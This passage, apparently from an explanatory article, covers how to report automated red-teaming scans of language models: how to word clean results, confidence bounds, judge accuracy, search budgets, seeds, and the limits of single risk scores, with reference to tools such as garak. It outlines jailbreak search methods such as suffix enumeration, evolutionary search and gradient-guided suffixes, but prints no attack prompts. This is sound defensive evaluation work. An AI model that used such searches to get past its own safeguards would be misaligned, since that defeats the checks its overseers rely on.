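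| Strongest claim | Failure rate on the stated distribution | Chance that this search would succeed again |

Kaur's template also includes how rewording the prompts changes the result and how much known attacks outperform held-out ones. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using a different judge for the final verdict from the one that guided the search, since the search may have learned to exploit the first judge's mistakes.

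Plotting success against budget would also help. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting the share of requests broken against the number of repeated attempts. After a clean scan this curve is flat at zero and gives little information, so the report should also show the same search's curve on the reference models. If the reference curve is still rising steeply at 500 queries, a clean scan of 500 queries probably stopped too soon. Another useful entry is the number of queries to first failure, with the unbroken requests included. When an attacker model does much of the computation, this entry also needs a figure in money or FLOPs.

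Third, the report should list untested regions, such as other languages, long conversations, images or tool use. If the scanner sorts inputs into a grid of categories, the list should also include any cell with only one or two attempts. The list can't be complete, because nobody can name every kind of input. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* therefore warns against presenting a count of findings as a fraction of all unknown vulnerabilities.

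The last entry is the random seed and starting input of every campaign. Two campaigns with the same seed on a deterministic model should be counted as one, because the second only repeats the first. garak leaves the seed unset unless the user supplies one. On a hosted model, even a recorded seed may not reproduce the outputs, so the tester should keep the full transcripts. CART, Zhang and colleagues' adaptive system, also labels every test as a replay of a stored prompt, an adaptation or a new invention. When its attacker or judge returns unreadable output, it saves a visible placeholder so that the round is still counted.

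### How to word a clean result

"No vulnerabilities found" could describe any of the searches in this example. More exact wording takes two or three sentences:

- **Bounded enumeration:** "We tested 200 listed suffixes on each of 10 requests under deterministic decoding. The judge flagged none of the 2,000 outputs. We did not test any other suffix or request."
- **Random sampling:** "The judge flagged none of 3,000 outputs to prompts drawn independently from the stated distribution. At 95% confidence, it would flag at most 0.1% of outputs on that distribution. It caught 80% of known failures in a separate check, which raises the bound on actual failures to about 0.12%."
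- **Evolutionary search:** "Ten independent campaigns of 500 queries found no failure. At 95% confidence, another campaign of this kind has at most a 26% chance of finding one. The same search found 18 of 20 planted failures in reference models."
- **Gradient-guided search:** "Ten searches from random 20-token suffixes, each with 250,000 loss evaluations, found no failure. We generated full replies for 100 suffixes per search. We did not try longer suffixes or reworded requests."

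The 80% and the 18 of 20 are invented for illustration, and a tester without such figures should write "not measured" instead. The gradient search would need far more computation than the 10,000-query scan allows. If the tester had run the search on a different open model and sent its suffixes to the target, the tester would have to report that, because suffixes often fail to transfer.

### The case for one score

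Many readers of a scan have to approve a release or choose between two products, and they will ask for a single number, which vendors supply. Palo Alto Networks' *Reports* describes a Risk Score for every Prisma AIRS scan, which customers can recalculate after overriding the judge's verdicts. A single number also helps track one system over time, as when Trend Micro plots attack success from scan to scan. If the prompts, the judge and the number of attempts stay fixed, a sudden rise in attack success is a good reason to investigate.

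Comparing different systems is harder. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on success rates that measure different things or measure them badly. Even with identical tests, detecting a difference between small rates takes a lot of data. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability takes about 3,679 prompts per model. The 3,000 samples in the example would be too few for this, although they are plenty to show that one model's rate is below 1%.

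garak's developers are frank about their own scores. Asked whether the results have scientific validity, garak's *FAQ* answers "No", because scores from different probes have no common scale. The tool can still produce a single number for a whole scan, which garak's *analyze* calls lossy and hard to compare between versions. Its relative scores compare a target with a set of other models. garak's *Calibration* points out that a target can do very well on this measure while failing most of its tests, if the other models fail even more.

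A scanner's overall score also depends on how it combines categories. If nine categories pass every test and a tenth passes 60%, the average is 96% and the minimum is 60%. garak uses the minimum by default and advises against averages. A drawback of the minimum is that it tends to fall as a scan adds categories. With 20 categories, a true failure rate of 1% in each and 50 tests per category, about a quarter of scans will contain a category with an observed failure rate of 6% or more by chance.

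The best compromise is probably a yes or no answer to a question the tester wrote down beforehand, such as whether the upper bound in every category is below its limit. A release manager can act on that answer, and the full table can follow for anyone who doubts it.

Most of the fuller report takes little extra work, since the scanner already has the counts, seeds and settings. By default, garak saves every prompt and output in its log. Measuring the judge and the search takes more work. Reading 200 outputs at a minute each takes over three hours, and running one 500-query campaign on each of 20 reference models uses another 10,000 queries, as many as the scan itself. The tester can reuse those measurements on later scans as long as the search and the judge stay the same, though the planted failures may become less realistic as models change.

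Publishing everything would also give attackers usable material and let developers train on the test prompts. Publishing only a summary of the counts, bounds and untested regions, and restricting the full log to auditors, would avoid most of that risk.
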